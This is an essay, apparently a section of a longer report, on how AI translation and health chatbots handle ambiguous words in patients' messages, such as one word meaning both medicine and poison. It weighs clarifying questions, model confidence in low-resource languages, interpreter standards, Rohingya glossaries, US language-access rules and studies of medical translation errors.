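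A system that weighs the value of each question may also need to ask fewer questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested such a system on household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of a simulated user's preferences, about 6 percentage points more than a system that always asked. A rival system specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. For merged words, the burden of asking may be small anyway. If one message in a hundred contained a dangerous merged word (an invented figure), asking about each would add one question per hundred messages.

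The system can also make each question easier to answer. *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (Sible and Chiang, 2025) describes a translation program that marks words it may have mistranslated so that the user can intervene. It finds them by measuring how sensitive the probabilities of the translated words are to small changes in the program's numerical representation of each original word. The user can then check the marked words instead of the whole message. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), questions were much less useful when people didn't answer in the robot's vocabulary, so describing two options to choose from would probably get more usable answers than asking "What do you mean?"

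Answering clarifying questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a door lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before they saw a chatbot's recommendation. They were more satisfied than the others, but they spent less time checking the recommendation and accepted more mistakes. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, a chatbot could ask whether someone wanted to install a lock themselves, follow that preference, and still recommend an installation that missed the deadline.

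The medical equivalent would be a mother who confirms that she means medicine and then doesn't check the dose. The study did not cover medical decisions, so the size of this effect in a clinic is unknown. But *c* should include this extra risk as well as the few seconds it takes to reply.

### Whether people will read a longer answer

Another objection is that people won't read an answer that covers every case. In a second set of interviews by Sayres and colleagues, a chatbot gave longer answers and put its questions in different places, sometimes in the middle of the text. People scanned these answers for what they needed, and only one of ten directly answered the chatbot's questions. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical. People still said they liked the longer answers, so liking an answer is not good evidence that someone read all of it.

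This objection is strong against long lists of possibilities, but weaker against a short reply that begins with advice common to both readings. "Call the poison centre now" can save the sleepy boy even if his mother reads nothing else. If the two readings need different advice, a reader who stops halfway may follow the wrong instructions. That harm belongs in *R* and is a reason to ask instead.

Models may need training to keep their answers short. Berant and colleagues gave models a penalty for each question and for each word of the answer, and asked them to balance these penalties against accuracy. Even when the penalty per word was highest, Gemini 3 Flash answered for several readings in 58 per cent of conversations. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to take the penalties into account. Its use of such answers fell from 29 to 9 per cent as the penalty per word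 rose. But their scoring treats all mistakes alike, and a medical version would need to give more weight to errors that could kill someone.

### Estimating the numbers for rare languages

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows *p* or *H*, especially for languages with little text online. The model's own confidence could be used to estimate *p*, but it may be least reliable in those languages, where the estimate matters most. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, the model was more confident in the right one 82 per cent of the time in English but only 60 per cent in the African languages. Chance would give 50 per cent in both cases.

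Grimbly then calculated that the models could match their English error rate in the African languages only if they answered no more than the 7.6 per cent of questions they were most confident about. The models' confidence was also poor on the hardest English questions, so question difficulty may explain some of the gap, but the practical problem for a clinic is the same either way.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage is probably not the solution. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several ways of measuring confidence in seven languages. The numbers that models stated were the least accurate guide to how often they were right. Dong and colleagues' method relies on such numbers, which they found less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. Confident wording is not a safe guide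 either. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11 per cent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 18 per cent in Mandarin, even though Mandarin is widely spoken.

*H* raises a different problem because, as Tsvilodub and colleagues point out, wasted time and irreversible harm have no obvious common unit. Clinicians could still place mistakes in rough categories, such as a wasted appointment, a delayed treatment or a possible death, and give each category a value. They would have to defend those values as judgments, because they can't determine by experiment how many needless questions are worth asking to save one child's life.

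The decision doesn't always need precise numbers. With a harm of 1,000 for a wrong guess, a burden of 1 for asking and an 80 per cent chance of a usable answer, asking is better whenever the chance that the word means poison exceeds 0.125 per cent. The system should therefore skip the question only if it is more than 99.8 per cent sure that the word means medicine, and Grimbly's results give little reason to trust a model's confidence that far in a rare language. If the harm were only 100, the threshold would rise to 1.25 per cent, far below the 10 per cent chance in the sleepy boy's case. For a dangerous merged word in a rare language, the safer default is to ask, or to give advice that suits both meanings if there isn't time to ask, unless the rest of the message plainly rules one of them out.

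## The view that trained people and agreed word lists should settle it

Even if a system asks a good question, the reply may contain another merged word. Some health workers and regulators would therefore leave the decision to people whose job is to find out what a speaker meant. Medical interpreters, who translate speech between patients and clinicians, have professional rules for unclear words. Translators can check written text, and a health service can agree with speakers of a language on which words to use. An AI system could still do much of the work, but it wouldn't choose between "medicine" and "poison" on its own.

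### What interpreters do with an unclear word

The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, an American body, sets out 32 rules in its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005). The first is to convey every message "without adding, omitting, or substituting". A merged word makes this hard. An interpreter who hears *pharmakon* and says "medicine" has added something the mother didn't say, so an accurate interpreter has to ask unless the context settles the meaning.

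Suppose a mother tells a nurse through an interpreter that her son drank some *pharmakon*. The interpreter would go through roughly four steps:

1. **Stop before choosing a word.** The International Medical Interpreters Association has a similar rule in its *Medical Interpreting Standards of Practice*, which it adopted in 1995 according to AHRQ's *Medical Interpreter Standards of Practice*, a US government page. Interpreters should make sure that they understand a message before they convert it.
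2. **Tell everyone.** In the Council's example, the interpreter announces "I, the interpreter, did not understand" and then says that a request for an explanation will follow. The mother and the nurse both hear this, so neither mistakes the question for the other's.
3. **Ask the speaker.** "What was it for?" avoids using the merged word again.
4. **Report the answer.** If the mother replies that it was for killing rats, the interpreter tells the nurse exactly that.

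The nurse now knows both the answer and that there was a doubt. If a chatbot asked the mother privately and passed on only the word "poison", the nurse could not check how it had reached that conclusion. A system could be as open as the interpreter by showing the nurse the original word, the question and the reply.

The 2005 standards give the example of an interpreter who doesn't know a technical term, but a merged word is often an everyday word that the interpreter knows well. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, part of a draft revision, says interpreters should also ask when they know a word but its meaning in context is unclear, and can ask patients to explain words whose meaning varies by region. In one scenario, a doctor tells a dying patient's family that the plan is "comfort measures only", and the interpreter asks whether this means stopping curative treatment, starting hospice care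 or treating only the pain. Interpreters should also reconsider their earlier choices as they learn more and openly correct any that turn out to be wrong, unlike a translation program that keeps its first choice for consistency.

Interpreters establish what someone meant, not whether it is true. The California Healthcare Interpreting Association's manual, CHIA (2017), tells them to keep their opinions to themselves even when they think a message is false. The Council's standards also bar them from giving patients medical advice. If a Malawian mother says *malungo*, the interpreter can ask whether she means malaria or any fever, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. The roles can overlap, though. CHIA's *California Standards for Healthcare Interpreters* (2003) treats interpreters as members of the care team, and the Council allows them to speak up if, for example, staff have overlooked a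 life-threatening allergy.

All this takes time, and UC Davis Health warns its clinicians that an interpreter may need longer than the original speaker to paraphrase an idea that has no equivalent in the other language. These documents are rules for conduct, so they don't show how often interpreters follow them. An interpreter who knows only one meaning of a word has no reason to stop, and the same may have been true of the Bolivian doctor in the Ramirez case.

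### How researchers check a translated questionnaire

An interpreter can question the patient in the room, but a printed questionnaire may go to thousands of people with nobody there to explain it. Researchers therefore look for misunderstandings before they use it. A careful check usually has four stages:

1. Two translators work separately and then compare their versions.
2. Another translator, who hasn't seen the original, puts the agreed version back into the original language. This is back-translation.
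3. A group of translators, clinicians and researchers compares all the versions and settles the wording.
4. Interviewers try the questionnaire on a few patients and ask them to explain each question in their own words. Researchers call these cognitive interviews.

The first stage can expose a problem when the translators disagree, as they did over how to say "chlamydia" in Vietnamese. Back-translation is less useful for merged words. If one translator uses *malungo* for "malaria" in "Have you had malaria?" and a second translates *malungo* back as "malaria", the result matches the original, although some women will think the question is about any fever. Cognitive interviews are more likely to find this, because a woman may explain that *malungo* is the shivering you get after walking home in the rain. The interviewer then learns of the other meaning before anyone marks her answer wrong.

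The number of interviews matters. If a share *r* of speakers understand a word in a second way, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen people will do so is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Eight interviews give an 83 per cent chance of finding the second meaning if a fifth of speakers use it, but only a 34 per cent chance if one in twenty do. Raising the chance to 90 per cent in the rarer case would take 45 interviews. If the second meaning belongs to a particular dialect, recruiting a few people who speak it is cheaper.

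This way, a developer can check anything the chatbot uses repeatedly, such as its emergency advice or the question it asks whenever someone writes *pharmakon*, but not its free-form answers, because nobody knows in advance what they will be.

### Word lists for the Rohingya camps

Health workers in Bangladesh had to agree on words quickly after some 700,000 Rohingya fled there from Myanmar, most of them in 2017. Many of the people hired to interpret for the refugees spoke Chittagonian. According to Translators without Borders' *Building a better dialogue around water, sanitation & hygiene (WASH) issues*, as many as 80 per cent of words are similar in Rohingya and Chittagonian, but the rest include important medical terms. A November 2017 survey of 570 refugees, cited in the radio network NHPR's report *Finding The Right Words To Help Rohingya Refugees*, found that almost two-thirds could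 not communicate with aid providers.

In June 2018, Translators without Borders, Oxfam and UNICEF released a glossary of about 180 terms in Rohingya, Chittagonian, Bangla, Burmese and English. Aid workers and refugees chose the terms in a focus group, and community members then worked on the translations with a linguist. The glossary has recordings as well as text, because Rohingya has no agreed script.

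One entry is *gaa-lamani biaram*, which Rohingya speakers use for diarrhoea. NHPR translates it literally as "my body is falling apart", while Translators without Borders gives "body coming down" for *gaa-lamani*. According to The Economist's *How language problems bedevil the response to crises*, the phrase baffled health workers, who routinely misdiagnosed diarrhoea in the first few months. Translators without Borders warns only that the literal translation can lead to confusion or misdiagnosis. Neither source gives a number of cases.

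A word list works well for this kind of misunderstanding. The patient knows what *gaa-lamani* means and the health worker doesn't, but the health worker can look it up without asking the patient. The list helps less with the next step, because people in the camps use their words for diarrhoea for several related conditions, and a nurse can't tell from the entry which one a patient has.

The glossary also introduced a standard term for chlorine tablets, *klorine bori*. Irene Scott, who ran the charity's work in Bangladesh, explained that if aid workers couldn't say what the tablets did, refugees might think the workers were trying to poison them. She was describing a risk, not something that had happened. The worry arose because strangers were asking traumatised people to put an unfamiliar substance in their drinking water. NHPR mentions no earlier term for the tablets that meant "poison",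 so its report doesn't show another case of one word covering both medicine and poison.

A standard name removes only part of that risk. *Klorine bori* means "chlorine tablet", which means little to people who have never heard of chlorine. The charity's own guidelines suggest a different term, *fani saaf goredhe bori*, or "water cleaning tablet". They also advise aid workers to mention *fitkiri*, a mineral that people in South Asia have traditionally used to clear cloudy water. The comparison probably reassures people more than either name does.

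Some entries were wrong or incomplete. For "complaint", the glossary gave *muadima*, but Khin Khin Hla, a Rohingya translator in the camps, pointed out that this means only a complaint in a court case. The charity's linguist, A.K. Rahim, agreed and said he would now choose *bisaar dohn*. The guidelines give *haiz* as the Rohingya word for menstruation, but The Economist reports that Rohingya speakers avoid it and say *gusol*, "shower". If a woman told a chatbot that her *gusol* was late, a glossary that listed only *haiz* would not help the chatbot infer that she might be pregnant.

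A list can also help a nurse ask about things the usual word leaves out. Some Rohingya, particularly women and older people, take herbal remedies they call *hwaabor dabai*, "dream medicine". These can be dangerous, because people may replace the plants they knew in Myanmar with unfamiliar ones from the hills around the camps. A patient asked about "medicine" may think only of the clinic's tablets, so asking about dream medicine by name is safer.

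### What US law requires

In the United States, the law already requires people to check some machine translations. About 28.5 million people there had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and one of its regulations, 45 CFR 92.201, covers language services. The government's online code has the text under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

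- The text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of someone with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

Most medical advice would meet at least one of them. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* reports the reasons given for the rule when it was proposed in 2022. The government said that machine translation had improved but mistakes could still have serious consequences, and that the studies it had reviewed found unacceptably high error rates. Those studies predate today's models, so they are weaker evidence now, but mistakes can still have serious consequences.

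The rule was in force on 20 July 2026, the date of the online text. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected sections, and 92.201 is not among them. HHS, the US health department, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing protections based on national origin. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* explains that the president's March 2025 order on English did not remove the duty to provide language services. In July 2026, HHS stopped holding organisations liable under Title VI, an older civil rights law, for policies that have unequal effects but do not intentionally discriminate. That may weaken another basis for complaints about language services, but it doesn't change the wording of 92.201.

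The rule fits merged words imperfectly. A translator who compares "My son drank some medicine" with the original will see that *pharmakon* could also mean poison. But the translator can't tell from the text which the mother meant, and 92.201 does not specifically require anyone to ask her. Software that sorts messages directly from the original language might never produce a translation to review. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a legal commentary, concludes that the framework neither clearly includes nor excludes live AI interpreting, though clinics must still offer a qualified interpreter when the rules call for interpreting. The rule may not cover a public chatbot whose maker receives no federal health money.

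### Machine drafts that linguists edit

Human review can also save time. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, compared three ways of translating the instructions families receive when a child leaves hospital. They took 20 English texts, averaging 75 words, written by doctors at a US children's hospital. ChatGPT-4o translated each into six languages. A professional linguist then edited the machine's draft, and a different linguist translated the English from scratch.

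Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced them. The table compares the ratings with those for the translations that linguists made from scratch.

| Language | Unedited ChatGPT-4o | Edited draft, overall quality | Minutes to edit | Minutes from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally lower | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
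| Armenian | Much lower | Higher | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Similar | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Generally lower | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Much lower | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 |

In Armenian, the unedited drafts scored 2.4 for overall quality, the linguists' own translations 3.6 and the edited drafts 3.9. Across all six languages, editing took an average of 7.1 minutes and translating from scratch took 16.8. Raters preferred the edited version 46.5 per cent of the time and the linguist's own translation 28.4 per cent of the time.

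The Somali linguist may have trusted the machine's drafts too much. The drafts were among the worst, yet the linguist spent under four minutes editing each one, while the Armenian drafts took about eleven minutes each. The edited Somali versions also scored lower than the linguist's own translations for fluency and for preserving the information in the original. Another possibility is that the linguist was a quick editor. Brewster and colleagues mention over-reliance as a general risk of human review, but their study can't separate the two explanations.

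ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, and the study used its first answer to a simple instruction, so output from current systems would probably need less editing. The raters agreed with one another only moderately in five of the six languages, so small differences in the scores are uncertain.

For merged words, the direction of translation matters more than the age of the model. The editors worked from English, so if a doctor had written "medicine", an editor could add a few words to the translation to rule out "poison". The study is therefore good evidence for having people check a hospital's instructions to patients. It doesn't show that an editor could work out what a patient meant by an ambiguous message, because none of the texts came from patients.

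A live interpreter can make up for some of this. Jue (2026), an emergency doctor in Seattle, asked hospital translators to translate machine-translated phrases back into English without seeing the originals. They found nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. She reports no error rates for this small experiment. She recommends sending discharge instructions to professional translators, or having an interpreter go through them with the patient. With an interpreter there, a patient can say that a word is confusing before going home.

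### When no interpreter is available

Many patients never get an interpreter. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026) found that interpreters for less common languages are hard to find, and that services rely too much on machine translation and untrained helpers, including children. In the Rohingya camps, patients told Translators without Borders that interpreters were routinely available only at a Turkish field hospital and at clinics run by Médecins sans Frontières. Shortages don't explain all of this. One organisation stopped hiring interpreters around 2020 because a senior manager believed staff had learned enough of the language.

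One reply is that a clinic doesn't need an interpreter for every message. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clinic receives 1,000 messages a month, ten of them contain a word whose meanings would be dangerous to confuse, and the context settles the meaning in half of those. The clinic would need an interpreter for five short conversations a month, which could take place by phone or video. The software could hold back messages containing words on a list of risky words, though it would miss any risky word that isn't on the list.

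Five calls a month are affordable, but a parent whose child has swallowed something can't wait for one. The US rule offers a possible model for emergencies. If someone is in immediate danger and no qualified interpreter is available, staff may temporarily rely on an untrained adult, or even a child. A qualified interpreter must then confirm or add to what they said. The rule doesn't give software this provisional role, but an AI system could have a similar one, giving urgent advice that fits both meanings of the word while the clinic finds an interpreter.

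Another objection is that people make mistakes too, so it is unfair to compare an AI system with an ideal interpreter when the real alternative is a hospital cleaner. This is a good reason to use a better tool than the cleaner, but it doesn't show that current models are better. That would require testing both on the same conversations. Professionals aren't perfect either. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, the linguists' own Bengali translations scored only 3.5 out of 5. Seven of the 29 patients in the camps did not trust interpreters to describe their illness accurately. Some wanted only Rohingya interpreters, and others wanted interpreters trained in the language or its medical terms.

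For such cases, the Council's draft sensibly says that interpreters should not accept work in a language that is merely close to their own. If they know the language but not the patient's regional variety, and nobody better is available, they should warn everyone that they may need to ask more questions. An AI system with little training in a patient's language could give the same warning and ask questions more readily.

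### Keeping a word list useful

Word lists go out of date and leave out many speakers. Refugees who arrived in Bangladesh after August 2017 used Burmese and Rakhine words that many Chittagonian interpreters didn't know. Translators without Borders made another glossary for north-eastern Nigeria, in Hausa and Kanuri, but people in Borno state alone speak 28 languages. Even a list in the right language can be wrong for the next district, as the Tanzanian names for fevers show.

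These problems are less serious if an entry lists what the reader should check instead of giving one fixed translation. The table contains suggested changes to some entries.

| Word | Simple entry | Safer entry |
|---|---|---|
| *Gaa-lamani* | Diarrhoea | Diarrhoea or a related condition. Ask about blood and how long it has lasted. |
| *Gusol* | Shower | May also mean menstruation. If possible, have a woman ask. |
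| *Malungo* | Malaria | May mean malaria or any fever. Where malaria is common, suggest a blood test. |
| *Muadima* | Complaint | A complaint in a court case. For other complaints, try *bisaar dohn*. |

Each entry should also record where people use the word in that sense and when a speaker last checked it. Entries for a language model should keep the word "may", so that the model still takes the rest of the message into account.

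Speakers can correct a list, as Khin Khin Hla did, but only if someone asks for their comments and acts on them. Interpreters are well placed to suggest corrections because the Council expects them to keep up with regional slang and changes in medical vocabulary. Software can quickly send a correction to every clinic, but it spreads mistakes just as quickly. A wrong entry in a shared list could mislead every clinic that uses it, whereas an interpreter who misunderstands *gusol* misleads only the people in one room. New entries for dangerous words should therefore go through the same kind of interviews as a questionnaire before anyone relies on them.

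## How often medical machine translation errs, and whether the tests would notice

How much human checking a clinic needs depends partly on how often its translation system makes mistakes. Supporters of inference can cite a study in which doctors and interpreters found almost nothing to correct, while supporters of human interpreters can cite one in which 92 per cent of the passages in one language contained an error that could affect a patient's care. Both results can be true because the studies used different systems and languages. But most of the studies tested translation from English written by health workers, so a system could regularly misread words with several medical meanings in patients' own messages without affecting those results.

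### Instructions that patients take home

Most of the research is about discharge instructions, the written advice hospitals give patients when they leave. Researchers look especially for clinically significant errors, which are translation errors that could cause harm by changing what a patient or clinician does.

Such errors were already fairly rare in Spanish several years ago. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study of Google Translate in which 2 per cent of Spanish sentences and 8 per cent of Chinese sentences carried a risk of harm.

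Machine translation did much worse in less common languages. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared the two programs with professional translators on 20 standard instructions for children's illnesses. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, the programs got ratings similar to the professionals'. In Haitian Creole, the rate of potentially clinically significant errors was 33.3 per cent for ChatGPT, 23.3 per cent for Google Translate and 8.3 per cent for the professionals. ChatGPT also did worse than Google Translate in *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024), mistranslating 24.2 per cent of Vietnamese sentences compared with 10.6 per cent. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models have changed so much.

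*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reported more encouraging results for ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. At least 90 per cent of the Spanish and Chinese sentences were accurate. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) gives the Russian figures as about 89 per cent for ChatGPT-4 and 80 per cent for Google Translate. At most 6 per cent of the sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error. But errors may be more common in some of the most important sentences. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, Khoong's poster on 50 real instructions, found that Google Translate was more likely to mistranslate sentences telling patients when to come back.

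Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, found far more errors. They divided 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators then graded a machine version and a human version of each section without knowing which was which. The table shows how many of each contained an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

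| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, human | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The error rate is much higher when counted by whole instruction than by section. Instructions had about 4.4 sections on average. If errors fell at random, a rate of 7 per cent per section would put at least one error in 1 − 0.93^4.4, or about 27 per cent, of whole instructions. A hospital could describe the same Spanish translations as 93 per cent safe by section or 76 per cent safe by instruction. The graders were probably strict, since they found an error of this kind in 59 per cent of the Chinese instructions translated by professionals.

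The machine was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a program built only for translation. The hospital had preferred it to a language model partly because staff feared that the latter would invent text. The results are therefore little evidence about language models, but they show that one wrong noun can change what a patient is told. In one translation, the "changes in sensation" that patients should expect after surgery became "changes in poetry". In another, a feeding tube became a test tube.

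Two studies of language models found fewer problems. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 randomly chosen instructions into Spanish. Two doctors and two interpreters gave the translations an average of 4.9 out of 5 for meaning and 5.0 for safety. They flagged only one, in which a reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". The team decided it was an acceptable regional alternative to *concusión*. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, translators into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese found no harmful errors by ChatGPT-4 and five in total by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. That study covered only four medical topics.

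Finding no harmful errors in 100 Spanish instructions is a good result, but it can't rule out rare ones. If 3 per cent of such translations were harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain none about one time in twenty. *Conmoción cerebral* is the opposite of a merged word, because it is one of two names for the same meaning.

### Newer models on health leaflets

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model translated 22 leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages, then translated its own translations back into English without access to the originals.

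A program called LaBSE compared the two English texts. It represents each text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (**u** · **v**) ÷ (|**u**| × |**v**|)

Identical texts score 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.90 as preserving meaning well. The models' averages ranged from 0.921 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.987 for Claude Opus 4.5. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which have the least web text of the eight languages, averaged 0.952, while the four with the most, including Spanish and Chinese, averaged 0.948. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

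For Haitian Creole this is a hopeful sign after the high error rates of 2024. But as Anyaegbuna and colleagues point out, failing to detect a difference does not prove that two groups are equal. In their own data, the languages with the most web text scored significantly higher (0.879) than the two with the least (0.837) when another program, COMET, compared the translations with professional ones.

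No bilingual person graded these translations. The researchers warn that similarity scores can miss an invented dose or a change from "take" to "do not take". They say their data can't justify relaxing human review of critical documents.

### Health questions in Hausa and Kinyarwanda

Two studies from 2026 tested how well models answer health questions in African languages, which is closer to what a chatbot does. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues wrote 12 questions in English about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and matching ones in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and neighbouring countries. Some questions asked about treatment, and others described an emergency, such as a child with malaria who could no longer drink.

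Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. A correct answer got 2 points, a partial one 1, a wrong or missing one 0 and a harmful one −1. Five small models that can run on a local computer without the internet averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), accessed through Google's Gemini service, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa and gave no harmful answers in either language.

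The exact size of the fall is uncertain, because the study had only 128 responses. The second rater put the small models slightly above zero in Hausa, at +0.18. The raters also disagreed about whether garbled replies to an emergency counted as harmful. The share of harmful Hausa answers from the small models is 38 per cent if they do and 25 per cent if they don't. Some failures would be obvious to a user, such as when one model timed out on most of the Hausa questions and another answered many of them in Swahili. These are less dangerous than a fluent answer that recommends the wrong drug.

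Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Experts rated 524 question-answer pairs on 11 measures. Gemini-2 and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and all five models tested scored higher than local clinicians. The models scored slightly lower in Kinyarwanda, but still higher than the clinicians.

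Both studies suggest that a strong model loses little in a language with less training text, but the Hausa study suggests that a small model can lose almost everything. This matters for merged words because a rural clinic with a poor internet connection may be able to run only a small model.

Neither study tested whether the models understood a particular ambiguous word, although the Hausa study came close by accident. Its question about traditional remedies for sickle cell disease used *agbo*, a term from Yoruba, another Nigerian language. The answers suggested that models had misunderstood the word, but the researchers could not cleanly separate this from poor medical judgment, as a test of merged words would have to do.

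### How a good score can hide one bad word

One wrong noun barely changes an average taken over whole documents. Suppose that one of 176 translated leaflets contained a disastrous mistake that lowered its similarity score from 0.95 to 0.70 (invented numbers). The overall average would drop by only 0.0014, about a third of the difference between the two language groups that Anyaegbuna and colleagues found not to be significant. One wrong noun in a long leaflet would probably lower its score by much less than 0.25.

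Even in short sentences, LaBSE can miss a reversal of meaning. Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, took 710 pairs of English statements that differed only in whether they contained "not" and had older translation programs translate each statement separately. One program produced identical Swahili sentences for 113 pairs, so at least one translation in each of those pairs had to be wrong. Wang and Hu then used LaBSE to compare each Swahili sentence with its English original, with the pass mark set so that at least 90 of 100 good human translations would pass. In 78 of the 113 pairs, LaBSE passed both translations.

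The English statements were artificial, and many contained underscores, as in "ham_to_cook", so we can learn little from them about how often a current system drops "not" from a normal sentence. The 78 passes are still a good reason not to treat a high LaBSE score as proof that every word is right.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that their translations are right either. Anyaegbuna and colleagues found that the four models' translations closely resembled one another, and argued that a model with systematic errors would have stood out. That is true of errors peculiar to one model, but models can also share a problem. If a language has one everyday word for medicine and poison, four good models may all use it, and all four translations will leave a reader equally unsure which is meant.

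All the studies of leaflets and discharge instructions described here tested translation from English, as do most tests of word choice. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a review that found higher error rates for translation into English, longer conversations and non-European languages. Standard leaflets are also less vague than a parent's message. "This vaccine can cause a fever" gives a translator more context than "he took some *pharmakon*".

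Testing systems on patients' real messages would help, but a small random sample could easily miss the problem. In the earlier example, five of the clinic's 1,000 monthly messages contained a dangerous merged word that the context didn't settle. At that rate, a random sample of 100 messages has a 61 per cent chance (0.995^100) of including no such messages, so a system could get a perfect score without being tested on any.

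### Why back-translation approves either meaning

Back-translation seems a natural safeguard for a nurse who can't read the patient's language. Suppose a mother writes that her son drank some *pharmakon*, by which she means poison.

1. The system translates her message as "My son drank some medicine."
2. It translates this back into her language. The usual word for medicine is *pharmakon*, so her original sentence returns.
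3. The two versions match, and the check passes.

Every step would have been the same whether she meant medicine or poison, so passing the check doesn't change the odds that she meant poison. The translation "My son drank some poison" would also have passed, because it too can come back as *pharmakon*.

Using a different model for the second step doesn't solve this. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tried it to see whether models are too lenient with their own work, and the average score changed by only 0.0009. This suggests that leniency had little effect on the scores, but *pharmakon* would still be the obvious word for medicine to a second model.

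Grammar can cause the same problem. *SemMT* (2020) points out that Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and plural. A Chinese message about tablets could become either "the tablet" or "the tablets" in English. Both could translate back to the original Chinese, so back-translation would not reveal that the system had guessed whether there was one tablet or more.

Translating out of English is different because the clinician's sentence makes her intended meaning clear. The table assumes the system uses *pharmakon* for both meanings and always translates it back as "medicine".

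| English original | What comes back | Result of the check | What the reader may understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your son drank medicine." | "Your son drank medicine." | Pass | Medicine or poison |
| "Your son drank poison." | "Your son drank medicine." | Fail | Medicine or poison |

Here the check catches the more dangerous mistake, although it passes a sentence that the reader could still misunderstand. Likewise, when Wang and Hu translated the identical Swahili sentences back into English and compared the meanings, both translations passed in only three of the 113 pairs. A Swahili sentence normally comes back as one English sentence, which can't match two originals with opposite meanings.

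A good translation program can remove this advantage. According to earlier research summarised in *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of farm machinery manuals, a program can recover the original content from a wrong translation. A bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat", for example, came back as perfect English. For merged words, this is sometimes harmless. If "the *pharmakon* for killing rats" comes back as "rat poison", the words "for killing rats" helped the program and will probably help the reader too.

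Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) defend back-translation in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, where they used it to rank six versions of language models. The ranking correlated at 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. Common tests of maths and general knowledge in other languages did not predict those ratings. *INVAR-Agri* describes research that reconciles this success with the failures, having found that back-translation scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. A hospital can reasonably use such scores to choose a translation system, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular message is safe.

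Back-translation can find some errors in translations into English. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a test on 3,000 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, with many difficult passages deliberately included. The researchers translated the English back into Pali and flagged the fifth of the passages that differed most from the original. These contained 67.1 per cent of the major errors, though about three in four flagged passages had no major error. The method works when the English leaves out or distorts something, because the back-translation then differs from the original. But a wrong translation of *pharmakon* can still come back as *pharmakon*, so the method would miss it.

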